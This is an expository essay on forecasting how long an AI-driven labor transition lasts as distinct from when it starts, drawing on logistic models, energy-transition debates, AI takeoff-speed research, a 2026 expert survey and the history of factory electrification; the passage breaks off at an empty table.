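# Forecasting how long an AI labor transition lasts, separately from when it starts

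## What the start, length and size of a labor transition are

An AI labor transition is a period in which AI takes over a substantial part of paid human work. It can be described by its start, length and size. Public debate is mostly about when the transition will start and how many jobs it will take. The economist Levy Yeyati (2026) argues in *Too Fast to Adjust* that research and policy have concentrated on how much work AI will automate, but that the speed matters at least as much.

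Two countries could begin to lose jobs to AI in the same year and each eventually lose one job in five, but over 5 years in one and 30 in the other. A perfect forecast of the start and size would be the same for both. But in the 30-year country, much of the loss can happen as people retire and firms leave their posts empty, and students can see which occupations are shrinking before they choose one. In the 5-year country, most of the people affected are in mid-career, and they need new work at about the same time.

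The start is the date by which AI has displaced 10% of the jobs it will eventually displace. The length is the time from that date until it has displaced 90% of them. The size is the share of all jobs that it has displaced by the end. Displacement means that AI has taken over a job or work that people used to do, so it includes vacancies that firms never fill as well as layoffs. The count doesn't subtract new jobs, so a country could have a transition of size 20% and finish with as many jobs as before if enough new work appeared.

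The thresholds are percentages of the final total, so nobody can date the start with confidence until they have some idea of the size. For example, if AI has displaced 2% of jobs, that is the start of a transition that eventually displaces 20%, but the halfway point of one that displaces 4%.

### Four clocks

Some of the disagreement about how fast AI will change work comes from people timing different things. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which draw on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, a code editor built around it is an innovation, and diffusion follows as people take up the product and later adapt to it. Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, so testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

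It helps to track four timelines separately in a labor transition: capability (what AI can do), adoption (how widely firms and people use it), displacement (how many jobs have been lost), and adjustment (how long the people who held those jobs take to settle into other work or leave the labor force).

People may use AI for far less than it could do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, combines estimates of what language models could do in theory with data on how people use them. In computer and mathematical work, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while actual use reached 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Both figures date from March 2026. The usage data come from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, so the 33% leaves out work that people do with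 other companies' models.

A firm may also adopt AI in every department without dismissing anyone, because it sells more or its staff move to other tasks. Adjustment can continue long after job cuts end. Levy Yeyati cites research on American localities exposed to Chinese import competition, where employment and wage losses lasted more than a decade.

Someone who predicts a 5-year transition because models are improving rapidly may not disagree with someone who predicts a 30-year one because of that decade of losses. The first is timing improvements in AI, and the second is timing the displacement of workers. The start, length and size defined above all describe displacement.

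### The logistic curve

New technologies tend to replace old ones along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last users change over. The simplest formula for such a path is the logistic curve, which Levy Yeyati uses for AI displacement. Let a(t) be the fraction of the eventual displacement that has happened by time t, let m be the midpoint (the date at which half of it has happened), and let κ, the Greek letter kappa, be the speed. Then

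a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − m)))

The fraction a grows by κ × a × (1 − a) per year. Early on, when a is tiny, growth is almost exponential, and a κ of 0.15 means the total number of lost jobs rises by about 15% a year. The factor (1 − a) slows growth as fewer vulnerable jobs remain.

To get the length, turn the formula round to give the date at which any fraction a is reached:

t = m + ln(a / (1 − a)) / κ

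At 90% the logarithm is ln 9, and at 10% it is −ln 9. Subtracting one date from the other gives

length = 2 × ln 9 / κ = ln 81 / κ ≈ 4.39 / κ

The yearly flow of displaced workers, as a share of the workforce, is the size times κ × a × (1 − a). The product a × (1 − a) is greatest at the midpoint, where a is one half and the product is one quarter. So

peak flow = size × κ / 4

Combining the two results eliminates κ. The peak flow is ln 3 × size / length, or about 1.1 × size / length, so for a given size, halving the length doubles the peak flow.

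Some real numbers make the difference plain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives the civilian labor force, meaning everyone aged 16 or over who has work or is actively looking for it, as 170.7 million in October 2026. It then shrank by about 178,000 in November, as Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported, which leaves about 170.5 million. A transition of size 20% would displace 34 million of them in all, at these peak rates:

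| Length (10% to 90%) | Speed κ | Peak flow, share of workers per year | Peak flow, people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.88 | 4.4% | 7.5 million |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 2.2% | 3.7 million |
| 20 years | 0.22 | 1.1% | 1.9 million |
| 30 years | 0.15 | 0.7% | 1.2 million |

At its peak, the 5-year path displaces workers at an annual rate above 7.1 million, the number of Americans the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as unemployed in October. Unemployment would not necessarily double, because some displaced workers would find new jobs within weeks and others would stop looking and no longer be counted as unemployed. The total for the busiest twelve months is slightly lower than the peak rate, at about 7.4 million people.

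The contrast does not depend much on the logistic shape. If a transition displaces 20% of workers in total and the middle 80% of those losses happen over 5 years, losses in that period average 3.2% of workers a year, or 5.5 million people. The peak must be at least that high on any path. Over 30 years, the same losses average about 0.5% a year.

Starting the transition ten years later changes only m in the formulas, and neither the length nor the peak flow depends on m. The whole curve shifts by ten years, and the peak is still 4.4% in the 5-year country and 0.7% in the 30-year country. The number of people at the peak changes only in proportion to the labor force. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by a million over the past year. Ten more years of decline at that rate would lower the 5-year peak from 7.5 million people to about 7.1 million.

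This is a property of the formula, and the start and the speed may still be linked in the actual economy. Levy Yeyati treats κ as the combined result of many firms' decisions about how soon and how thoroughly to adopt AI. Firms that begin ten years later would be deciding about different AI systems and might well adopt them at a different speed.

### What one counts, and from when

Energy researchers have long debated how much time a society takes to move from one fuel or device to another, and much of the disagreement depended on how they measured it. The geographer Vaclav Smil holds that such changes take decades at best. Sovacool (2016) countered this view in *The history and politics of energy transitions* with ten cases, giving the time each took to go from 1% to 25% of its market. Flex-fuel cars in Brazil, which run on any mixture of petrol and ethanol, took 1 year. Oil in Kuwait took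 2, nuclear electricity in France 11, and air conditioning in the United States 16.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied to a journal article in which Sovacool used the same cases. They objected first to his thresholds. Historical studies of energy usually time the rise from 1% to 50%, which on a logistic curve takes about as long as the rise from 10% to 90%. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet argued that Sovacool had halved the durations by stopping at 25%, and that one should double them before comparing.

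Grubler and colleagues doubled the time from 1% to 25% to estimate the time from 1% to 50%, which is too large a correction. On the logistic curve they use, the first takes 3.5/κ and the second 4.6/κ, where κ is the growth rate, so the right multiplier is about 1.3. They excluded Kuwait and the Brazilian cars as not comparable and got 6 to 32 years for the remaining cases. With the smaller multiplier, the range is roughly 4 to 21 years. The western European transitions they compared with these cases took 47 to 69 years, so the difference in thresholds explains only a little of the gap.

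Two people describing the same curve can report quite different lengths if they use different thresholds. In *The 'b's' Knees*, Levinson compared the usual rules for dating the stages of logistic growth and showed that each amounts to picking a pair of percentages. A window from 15% to 85% lasts 3.5/κ. A rule that uses the moments when growth speeds up and slows down most sharply gives a window from 21% to 79%, which lasts 2.6/κ. For the 30-year country, these rules give lengths of 24 and 18 years, although the job losses happen at the same times. Levinson advises stating which convention is used.

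The early tail is a bigger problem, because on the 30-year curve the rise from 1% to 10% takes another 16 years, all before the start as defined here. Grubler and colleagues objected that Sovacool's fast cases leave out this formative phase, in which people test and refine a technology before it takes off. They cite an average formative phase of 22 years for 16 energy technologies, counted until 2.5% of potential users had adopted them.

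Sovacool conceded much of this, writing that the apparent speed of a transition can have less to do with what happened than with "what or when one counts". Kuwait's move to oil could be dated from the first concession in 1934, the first exploratory wells in 1937, commercial production in 1946 or the first refinery in 1949. Air conditioning could be dated from Willis Carrier's system of 1902 or the affordable mass-produced unit of 1947. Brazil's flex-fuel transition took one year, more than twenty, almost thirty or more than eighty, depending on the event one picks. An AI transition could likewise be dated from the first capable model, the first popular product or the first large layoff, which is a reason to define its start by a level of displacement rather than by an event.

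Grubler and colleagues also objected that the Brazilian figure measures sales of new cars, which is a flow, while the state of the country's transport depends on the stock of cars on the road. Flex-fuel models made up 90% of new sales in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010. Similarly, every new car in the United States had a catalytic converter within a year of the regulation, but converters took 10 years to reach 80% of the fleet and 20 years to reach 98%.

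Hiring changes employment gradually, just as new sales change the fleet. If firms stopped recruiting junior translators next year, vacancies would show a finished transition within months, but the number of working translators would show one lasting decades, as people already in the job retired or moved on. Both measures would be accurate, but the definitions here refer to employment.

The size of a transition also depends on what is counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs one survey that counts each worker once and another that counts a person once for every job held. Taking 20% of the 163.6 million people in work, rather than of everyone working or looking for work, lowers the 5-year peak from 7.5 million to 7.2 million. Counting tasks makes a bigger difference, because AI can take over a fifth of all tasks by doing a fifth of each worker's tasks, and it is far from clear how many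 jobs that removes.

After these corrections, the fast and slow energy transitions still differ in kind. Sovacool's fast cases mostly swapped one device or fuel for another within an existing system, often with a government paying for the change or pushing for it. Slow transitions, such as the spread of electricity, required people to build several technologies, networks and institutions together. Grubler and colleagues illustrate this with American railways, where replacing steam locomotives took 12 years, improving the track with treated ties took 26, and building the network took 54. The Soviet Union, under central planning, took 13 years to replace its steam locomotives.

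Sovacool and Geels (2016) replied to critics in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, asking analysts to consider how speeds differ between the parts of an energy system and between scales. The question remains open. Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* that several low-carbon transitions were speeding up and that researchers had made little attempt to explain comprehensively how this happens.

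The length of a labor transition depends on the scale at which it is measured. Suppose that each occupation goes through its own 5-year transition, but the midpoints are spread evenly over 20 years, with customer service early and nursing late. The transition across the whole economy then lasts about 16 years, and at its peak it displaces 1% of workers a year, instead of the 4.4% it would displace if all occupations changed at the same time. Even a correct 5-year forecast for customer service would be little help in forecasting the transition for the whole workforce without an estimate of how far apart the occupations will start.

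## Whether the length can be forecast independently of the start

The start and the length are separate in the logistic formula, but in the economy they are independent only if knowing when a transition starts gives no information about how long it will take.

### The case for separate forecasts

The start and length of a transition have largely different causes. Firms can't hand a task to AI until some system does it well enough at an acceptable price, so the start depends on AI research. The length depends more on how quickly firms reorganize, which workers they can legally dismiss, and how many people retire each year. A research breakthrough could bring the start forward by years without changing any of these.

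Forecasting the length also requires different evidence from forecasting the start. *Position* (2026), which treats predicting AI's effects on work as a problem for machine-learning researchers, lists the tasks AI can do and the tasks people actually use it for as separate things to predict, along with employment and wages. A forecaster of the start will look at tests of ability such as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on workers' evaluations of AI on thousands of realistic text-based tasks. It mainly finds that AI's success rate falls only gently as tasks get longer, so better models improve performance across many kinds of work at once. This helps in judging when AI could start to displace people widely, but estimating how long an insurer takes to reorganize its claims department requires data on firms and on earlier technologies.

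A government also needs a forecast of the start to know when to have a retraining program ready, and a forecast of the length to decide how many places to fund. Levy Yeyati models a retraining system just large enough for the peak of a transition lasting about 15 years. If the transition takes 4.4 years instead, the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8% to 26%. The result would be the same whether the transition started in 2027 or 2037.

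The division of causes is only approximate, though. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, attributes the late arrival of job losses partly to firms moving people to other tasks when AI takes over their old ones. It adds that the decision to automate depends on what workers cost compared with the technology, and that platform workers are often cheaper. So firms and wages also affect the start, and AI research can affect the length.

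### Why the two may be linked

Some of the link between start date and length comes from how forecasters define the start. If a transition lasts 10 years from the point where 10% of the eventual displacement has happened, and takes 2.5 of those years to reach 25%, a forecaster who dates the start at 25% will report a start 2.5 years later and a length of 7.5 years. In a pool of forecasts that use different thresholds, late starts will seem to go with short transitions. Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem, because someone with a low bar for "human-level" will date it early and then expect a long wait for anything far beyond it.

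The pace of AI progress links the transition's length to its start. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), firms begin to replace workers when AI's productivity passes one threshold and finish when it passes a higher one. The ratio of the higher threshold to the lower measures how far AI must improve during the transition. The ratio is large when the AI industry employs few workers of the kind AI replaces, because it then can't absorb the workers that other industries let go.

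Converting that ratio into years requires assuming a rate of progress. Suppose AI's productivity must double twice before firms start replacing workers and three more times before they finish. If it doubles every year, the transition starts in 2 years and lasts 3. If it doubles every three years, the transition starts in 6 years and lasts 9. An earlier start would therefore go with a shorter transition, because faster progress causes both.

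Overhang works in the opposite direction. It is AI ability that already exists but that people aren't yet using. In computer work, for example, models could speed up far more tasks than people use them for. Suppose a country bars AI from legal work until 2040. When the ban ends, its law firms can buy everything developers have built in the meantime, without waiting for AI to improve task by task, so the transition starts late but goes faster. Firms still need time to retrain partners, rewrite contracts and persuade clients, so a late start shortens only the part of the transition they would have spent waiting for better AI.

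AI researchers often use "overhang" to mean a large stock of unused computing power, which would let developers build much stronger systems quickly. In a 2023 statement that the forum LessWrong carried as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that if AGI came early, AI's abilities would probably rise more slowly afterwards, because developers would have less spare computing power. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a moratorium on large training runs would increase the overhang.

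Regulation can affect both when the transition starts and how long it lasts, and the effect on length depends on the rule. A temporary ban delays the start and may shorten the transition. A permanent rule, such as requiring a licensed professional to sign every document, delays the start and lengthens the transition. The effect of spending also depends on its purpose. More spending on AI research could bring the start forward and, if firms are waiting for better models, shorten the transition. Spending on software that fits AI into particular firms would shorten the transition even if the models stayed the same.

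### A forecast of length for each start

Since these links point in different directions, it's hard to be confident even about the sign of the overall correlation. A forecaster doesn't have to assume independence to deal with this. The probability of an early start and a short length is

P(early and short) = P(early) × P(short | early)

where the bar means "given". Independence is the special case in which P(short | early) equals P(short | late). Forecasting the length separately for each possible start makes no such assumption, and it still keeps the evidence about firms and labor markets apart from the evidence about AI research.

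As an example with invented numbers, suppose a transition is certain to come, with a 50% chance of starting by 2030 and a 40% chance of lasting under ten years. If start and length are independent, the chance of both is 20%. If overhang matters, so that a short transition has a probability of 25% after an early start and 55% after a late one, the overall chance of a short transition is still 40%, but the chance of an early and short one drops to 12.5%. If the shared pace of AI progress matters more and those two probabilities are swapped, the chance of an early and short transition is 27.5%.

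| Outcome | Independent | Late starts go faster | Early starts go faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts by 2030, under 10 years | 20% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Starts by 2030, 10 years or more | 30% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Starts after 2030, under 10 years | 20% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Starts after 2030, 10 years or more | 30% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| *All starts by 2030* | *50%* | *50%* | *50%* |
| *All lengths under 10 years* | *40%* | *40%* | *40%* |

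A forecaster who publishes only the overall chance of an early start and the overall chance of a fast transition leaves out the chance of both, which is the number a labor ministry would most want. If one of the published chances is 50% and the other is 40%, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 40%.

The link also determines how a forecaster should update if the transition starts by 2030. One who thinks the start and length are independent should keep the chance of a short transition at 40%. One who expects later transitions to be faster should lower it to 25%, and one who expects earlier transitions to be faster should raise it to 55%.

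### The debate about takeoff speeds

Writers on AI risk have argued about a similar pair of quantities for more than a decade. They use "timelines" for the date at which AI reaches roughly human ability and "takeoff speed" for how fast it goes from modest to overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

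Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thought a slow takeoff more likely, but defined it differently. In a slow takeoff by this definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. According to Tom Davidson's 2023 draft *Takeoff speeds report*, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would greatly accelerate growth.

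If Christiano is right, the date of the first large effects depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, big economic changes come years before the most powerful systems, while in a fast one they arrive almost together. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, however, argues that AI could improve gradually but remain so small a part of the economy that output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything. Economic statistics would then change quickly even though the technology had improved slowly.

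Davidson tried to put numbers on the question. The measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task counted by how much people earned doing it in 2020. The summary that Open Philanthropy, the funder Davidson worked for, published describes a calculation of distance divided by speed:

- The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the stronger AI. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.
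- The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows, through better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending. A simple version has it growing by about half a factor of ten a year, so a gap of four factors of ten takes 8 years.

Modeling human investment more carefully lengthened this to 12 years. Davidson then let AI take over part of AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next, and the time dropped to 5 years. Finally, Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. The median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

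The speed of takeoff and the date of AGI are linked in two ways, with opposite signs. One link, described by Davidson (2023) in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, is that if AGI is easy to develop, it comes sooner and the takeoff is also faster. The gap between AI that does 20% of tasks and AGI would be fairly small, and developers would still have room to grow quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff under three years at about 50% with a median requirement of 10³⁶ computing operations using 2020 algorithms, and at about 70% with 10³¹.

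If one holds the difficulty of AGI fixed, the link reverses, and later starts go with shorter takeoffs. In Davidson's model, making the takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years, because weaker systems have less time to speed up research. The 20% milestone therefore comes five years later, three because of the delay in full automation and two because of the shorter takeoff.

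The same start date can imply different lengths, depending on the reason for it. Two people might both expect a start in 2040, one because AGI is very hard to build and the other because AI gives little useful help until it is close to AGI. In Davidson's model, the first should expect a long takeoff and the second a short one. A forecast of length based on the start date should therefore also account for the reason for that date, where it is known.

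All of these numbers measure what AI could do. Davidson counts a task as one that AI can "readily" do if organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year by treating them as a priority. Most organizations have other priorities, so this definition leaves out much of what makes a labor transition slow. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* described the starting point as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, which could easily lead readers to mistake three years for a forecast of how fast jobs will be lost.

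Davidson guessed that, if AI reliably does what people want, its actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks. The reasons were the usual delays in adopting technology, resistance from workers and organizations who would lose out, and caution about handing decisions to machines. The transition could be faster if AI companies keep their best systems for their own research and then release them all at once, or if very capable AI helps people get past these barriers. Davidson wasn't confident about the ten years, and wrote in the *Takeoff speeds report* that how fast AI affects the world probably matters more than how fast its abilities improve, but is harder to forecast.

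If AI's ability does rise from 20% to 100% of tasks in 3 years and its use takes 10 years to do the same, AI research stops being the constraint early in the transition. For most of the remaining time, the pace depends on firms, laws and labor markets. The length would then depend less on AI progress than the opposing links in Davidson's model suggest, though it would still depend on how much people resist.

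A later reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* still considered its model the best available for takeoff. The step that shortened the model's estimate most, AI speeding up its own development, has also become easier to observe. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figures on its use of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, and several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents handled much of that work. People still chose the research priorities, however, and stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. These figures support the idea that AI is helping to build better AI, but they don't measure the speedup. They also cover only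 research at one company, where using AI doesn't require changing labor contracts or persuading regulators.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about its effects?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey to separate AI progress from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only a small minority of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, and the researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region to partly correct for this.

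Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
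- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI would be able to do, and that law, custom or practical difficulties could delay its use. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

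Respondents then forecast the economy, first as they expected it to turn out and again assuming the rapid scenario happened. They also gave forecasts for the other two scenarios and judged six policies. The table shows the median forecasts for labor force participation, which is the labor force as a share of all adults, and for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over the five years before each date. The first number in each cell is what the group actually expected, and the second assumes rapid progress.

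| Group | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% |
| AI experts | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% |
| Public | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% |

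Labor force participation stood at 62.6% in January 2025. Much of the expected fall comes from an aging population, so Karger and colleagues compared economists' forecasts for 2050 in the slow scenario (59.2%) and the rapid one (55.0%). They attributed the difference, around 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists were far from sure of these figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, which led the survey, gives their typical 80% range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%.

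Economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 while the economy stayed near its usual path. Their most common explanation was that AI's effects would spread slowly, since general-purpose technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

Karger and colleagues next asked why forecasts differ. They cite a 2025 argument by Cunningham that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On that view, people who expected the same AI progress would mostly agree about jobs and growth.

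To test this, they fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts and combined the distributions. They grouped the slow and moderate scenarios together, so there were two cases, rapid and not rapid. Let Y be the outcome, R the scenario and I the individual forecaster. The total variance of the combined forecast splits up as

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R])

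E means an average and V a variance. The terms are, in order, what each person is unsure of within a scenario, how far people disagree within a scenario, and how far the average outcome differs between scenarios. The researchers then divided the last term into people's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and their disagreement about its probability. For economists, the shares of the total were:

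| Source of variance | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

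Disagreement about AI's effects explains far more of the variation in these forecasts than disagreement about AI progress, which explains almost none. The AI experts were even more divided about effects. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about the outcome within a given scenario made up 62% of the variance in their forecasts, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was made up 0.7%.

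The last row is small partly because the economists' probabilities of rapid progress were close together, with the middle half between about 7% and 20%. Expected participation in 2050 is roughly 4 points lower with rapid progress than without it, so moving from 7% to 20% changes a person's overall forecast by only half a point, compared with a standard deviation of 6.7 points for the combined forecast. A panel that included many people who were nearly certain of rapid progress would have produced a larger value in that row. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss the most extreme views in the AI industry.

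Grouping the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario anything from a 17% to a 60% chance, and the calculation counts the effect of that as disagreement about economics. The effect seems small, since economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that it accounts for about 2 of the 16 points of disagreement about growth within a scenario. The researchers also note that two people may imagine different abilities when they read the same scenario, but they found the written explanations fairly consistent.

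A second panel supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month, asked its members a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the 10% in the main survey. But economists in the two panels made similar forecasts for growth if rapid progress happened, 3.0% against 3.3% for 2030 and 4.0% against 3.5% for 2050. This suggests that people can differ a good deal about how soon AI will become very capable while agreeing about what would follow.

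If all these experts learned tomorrow exactly how capable AI would be in 2030, most of their uncertainty about jobs would remain, and only evidence about the economy could reduce it. This is good support for making separate forecasts, but not for treating them as independent. Every group expected lower labor force participation and higher growth with rapid AI progress than without it, so their economic forecasts depend on what they assume about AI.

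The survey also covers participation in 2050 rather than length, and participation combines the start, length and size of a transition in one number. A transition that displaces 20% of workers and reaches its midpoint in 2050 will have displaced 10% of them by then, whether it started in 2035 and takes 30 years or started in mid-2047 and takes 5. Displacement lowers participation only if the displaced workers stop looking for work, so participation would also not reflect those who found another job or were still searching.

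The economists' answers contain one hint about pace. Their median forecasts for participation in the slow and rapid scenarios differ by 2.2 points in 2030 and 4.2 points in 2050. Taken at face value, a little over half of AI's effect on participation by 2050 would come within about five years, and the rest would take another twenty. But those medians may come from different people in each year, and nobody said that the effect would be complete by 2050. To get a length from such a panel, a survey would have to ask how many years AI will take to go from displacing a tenth of the jobs it will eventually displace to displacing nine-tenths, first supposing that it reaches the first tenth by 2030, and then supposing that it does so only in 2040.

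## Electricity, computers and the usual pace of new technologies

Economists who expect AI to change work slowly usually have electricity and computers in mind, as those in Karger and colleagues' survey did. Both are general-purpose technologies, for which Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, apply three tests: they spread to most sectors, keep getting better and cheaper, and make other inventions easier. Electricity is easier to measure than computers because figures for the horsepower in American factories go back to 1869 and distinguish electric motors from steam engines and water wheels.

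### How factories changed over to electric motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine drove every machine in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and the countershafts to the machines. The whole network turned all day, no matter how few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

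At first, manufacturers replaced only the engine. From about 1883, some used an electric motor to turn the same line shafts and left everything between the shafts and the machines unchanged. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Printers and clothing makers were the first to switch, because they needed clean, steady power. In 1891, though, a big steam engine was still cheaper to run for a factory that used a lot of power.

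In the 1890s, some firms adopted group drive, in which they divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. With group drive, a firm could stop one set of machines while the others kept running, and it typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. The coal savings did little to lower its costs, because fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production.

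The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, and machines in a group rarely all need full power at once. Counting only energy savings, unit drive was slightly cheaper at best. But machines no longer had to stand near a shaft. Manufacturers could arrange them in the order of the work, run overhead cranes through the space that belts had filled, light the rooms properly, and extend a building without rehanging the shafts. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

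So some people understood the advantages of unit drive by 1901, yet it became the usual method only in the 1920s. Devine's account suggests several reasons:

- Toolmakers designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive.
- Most factories had to generate their own electricity. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity ran on power made on site. By 1919, 57% ran on power from utilities.
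- Few manufacturers would scrap equipment that still worked. Utilities found it easier to sell to firms that were building new plants.

The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright put most weight on the last of these. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), they argue that before the 1920s, replacing factories that were still usable was mostly unprofitable. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, and high investment in the 1920s let firms build new single-story plants around unit drive.

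Productivity growth rose after factories were rebuilt, not when they installed their first motors. Devine reports that output per man-hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. The second figure is an average over several decades, and growth rose more sharply at first. David and Wright estimate 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1% from 1919 to 1929. Growth in overall productivity, which counts capital as well as labor, sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

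David and Wright think the productivity surge came from the new factories combining with changes in the labor market. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, mainly because the war and then new laws had stopped mass immigration from Europe. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. If David and Wright are right, the timing of the gains from electricity depended partly on events unrelated to the technology.

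### The length of electrification

Devine gives the electric share of all the power capacity that drove factory machinery. It was under 5% in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Taking 5% and 78% as two points on a logistic curve that ends at 100% gives

κ = [ln(0.78 / 0.22) − ln(0.05 / 0.95)] / 30 ≈ 0.14

and a length of 4.39 / 0.14, or about 31 years. The curve passes 10% in 1904, 50% around 1920 and 90% in 1935. Jovanovic and Rousseau use a different rule. They start the clock when electricity supplied 1% of the power in the median industry, in 1894, and stop it when the curve flattened out, in about 1929, which gives 35 years.

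The 31 years don't include the time electric motors took to reach 10% of capacity. They first drove factory machinery in about 1883, still had less than 5% of capacity 16 years later, and took another five years to reach 10%. Counting from the first motor to the 90% mark would give 52 years, with two-fifths of that time coming before the 10% mark.

Popular accounts often mix up how long a technology takes to take off and how long it then takes to spread. David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made the comparison between electricity and computers famous. According to the summary in History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign of businesses becoming more efficient. The productivity gains came in the 1920s, so people say that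 electricity took forty years. But that figure runs from the first power stations to the first large gains, so it measures neither period.

The logistic curve is also only a rough fit. It predicts 18% in 1909 and 47% in 1919, both about 6 or 7 points too low. The early data are further off. Devine reports a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors in American factories in 1889, out of a total of 5.8 million, or about 0.3%. Estimating κ separately for each decade gives:

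| Decade | Electric share at start and end | Speed κ | Length at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
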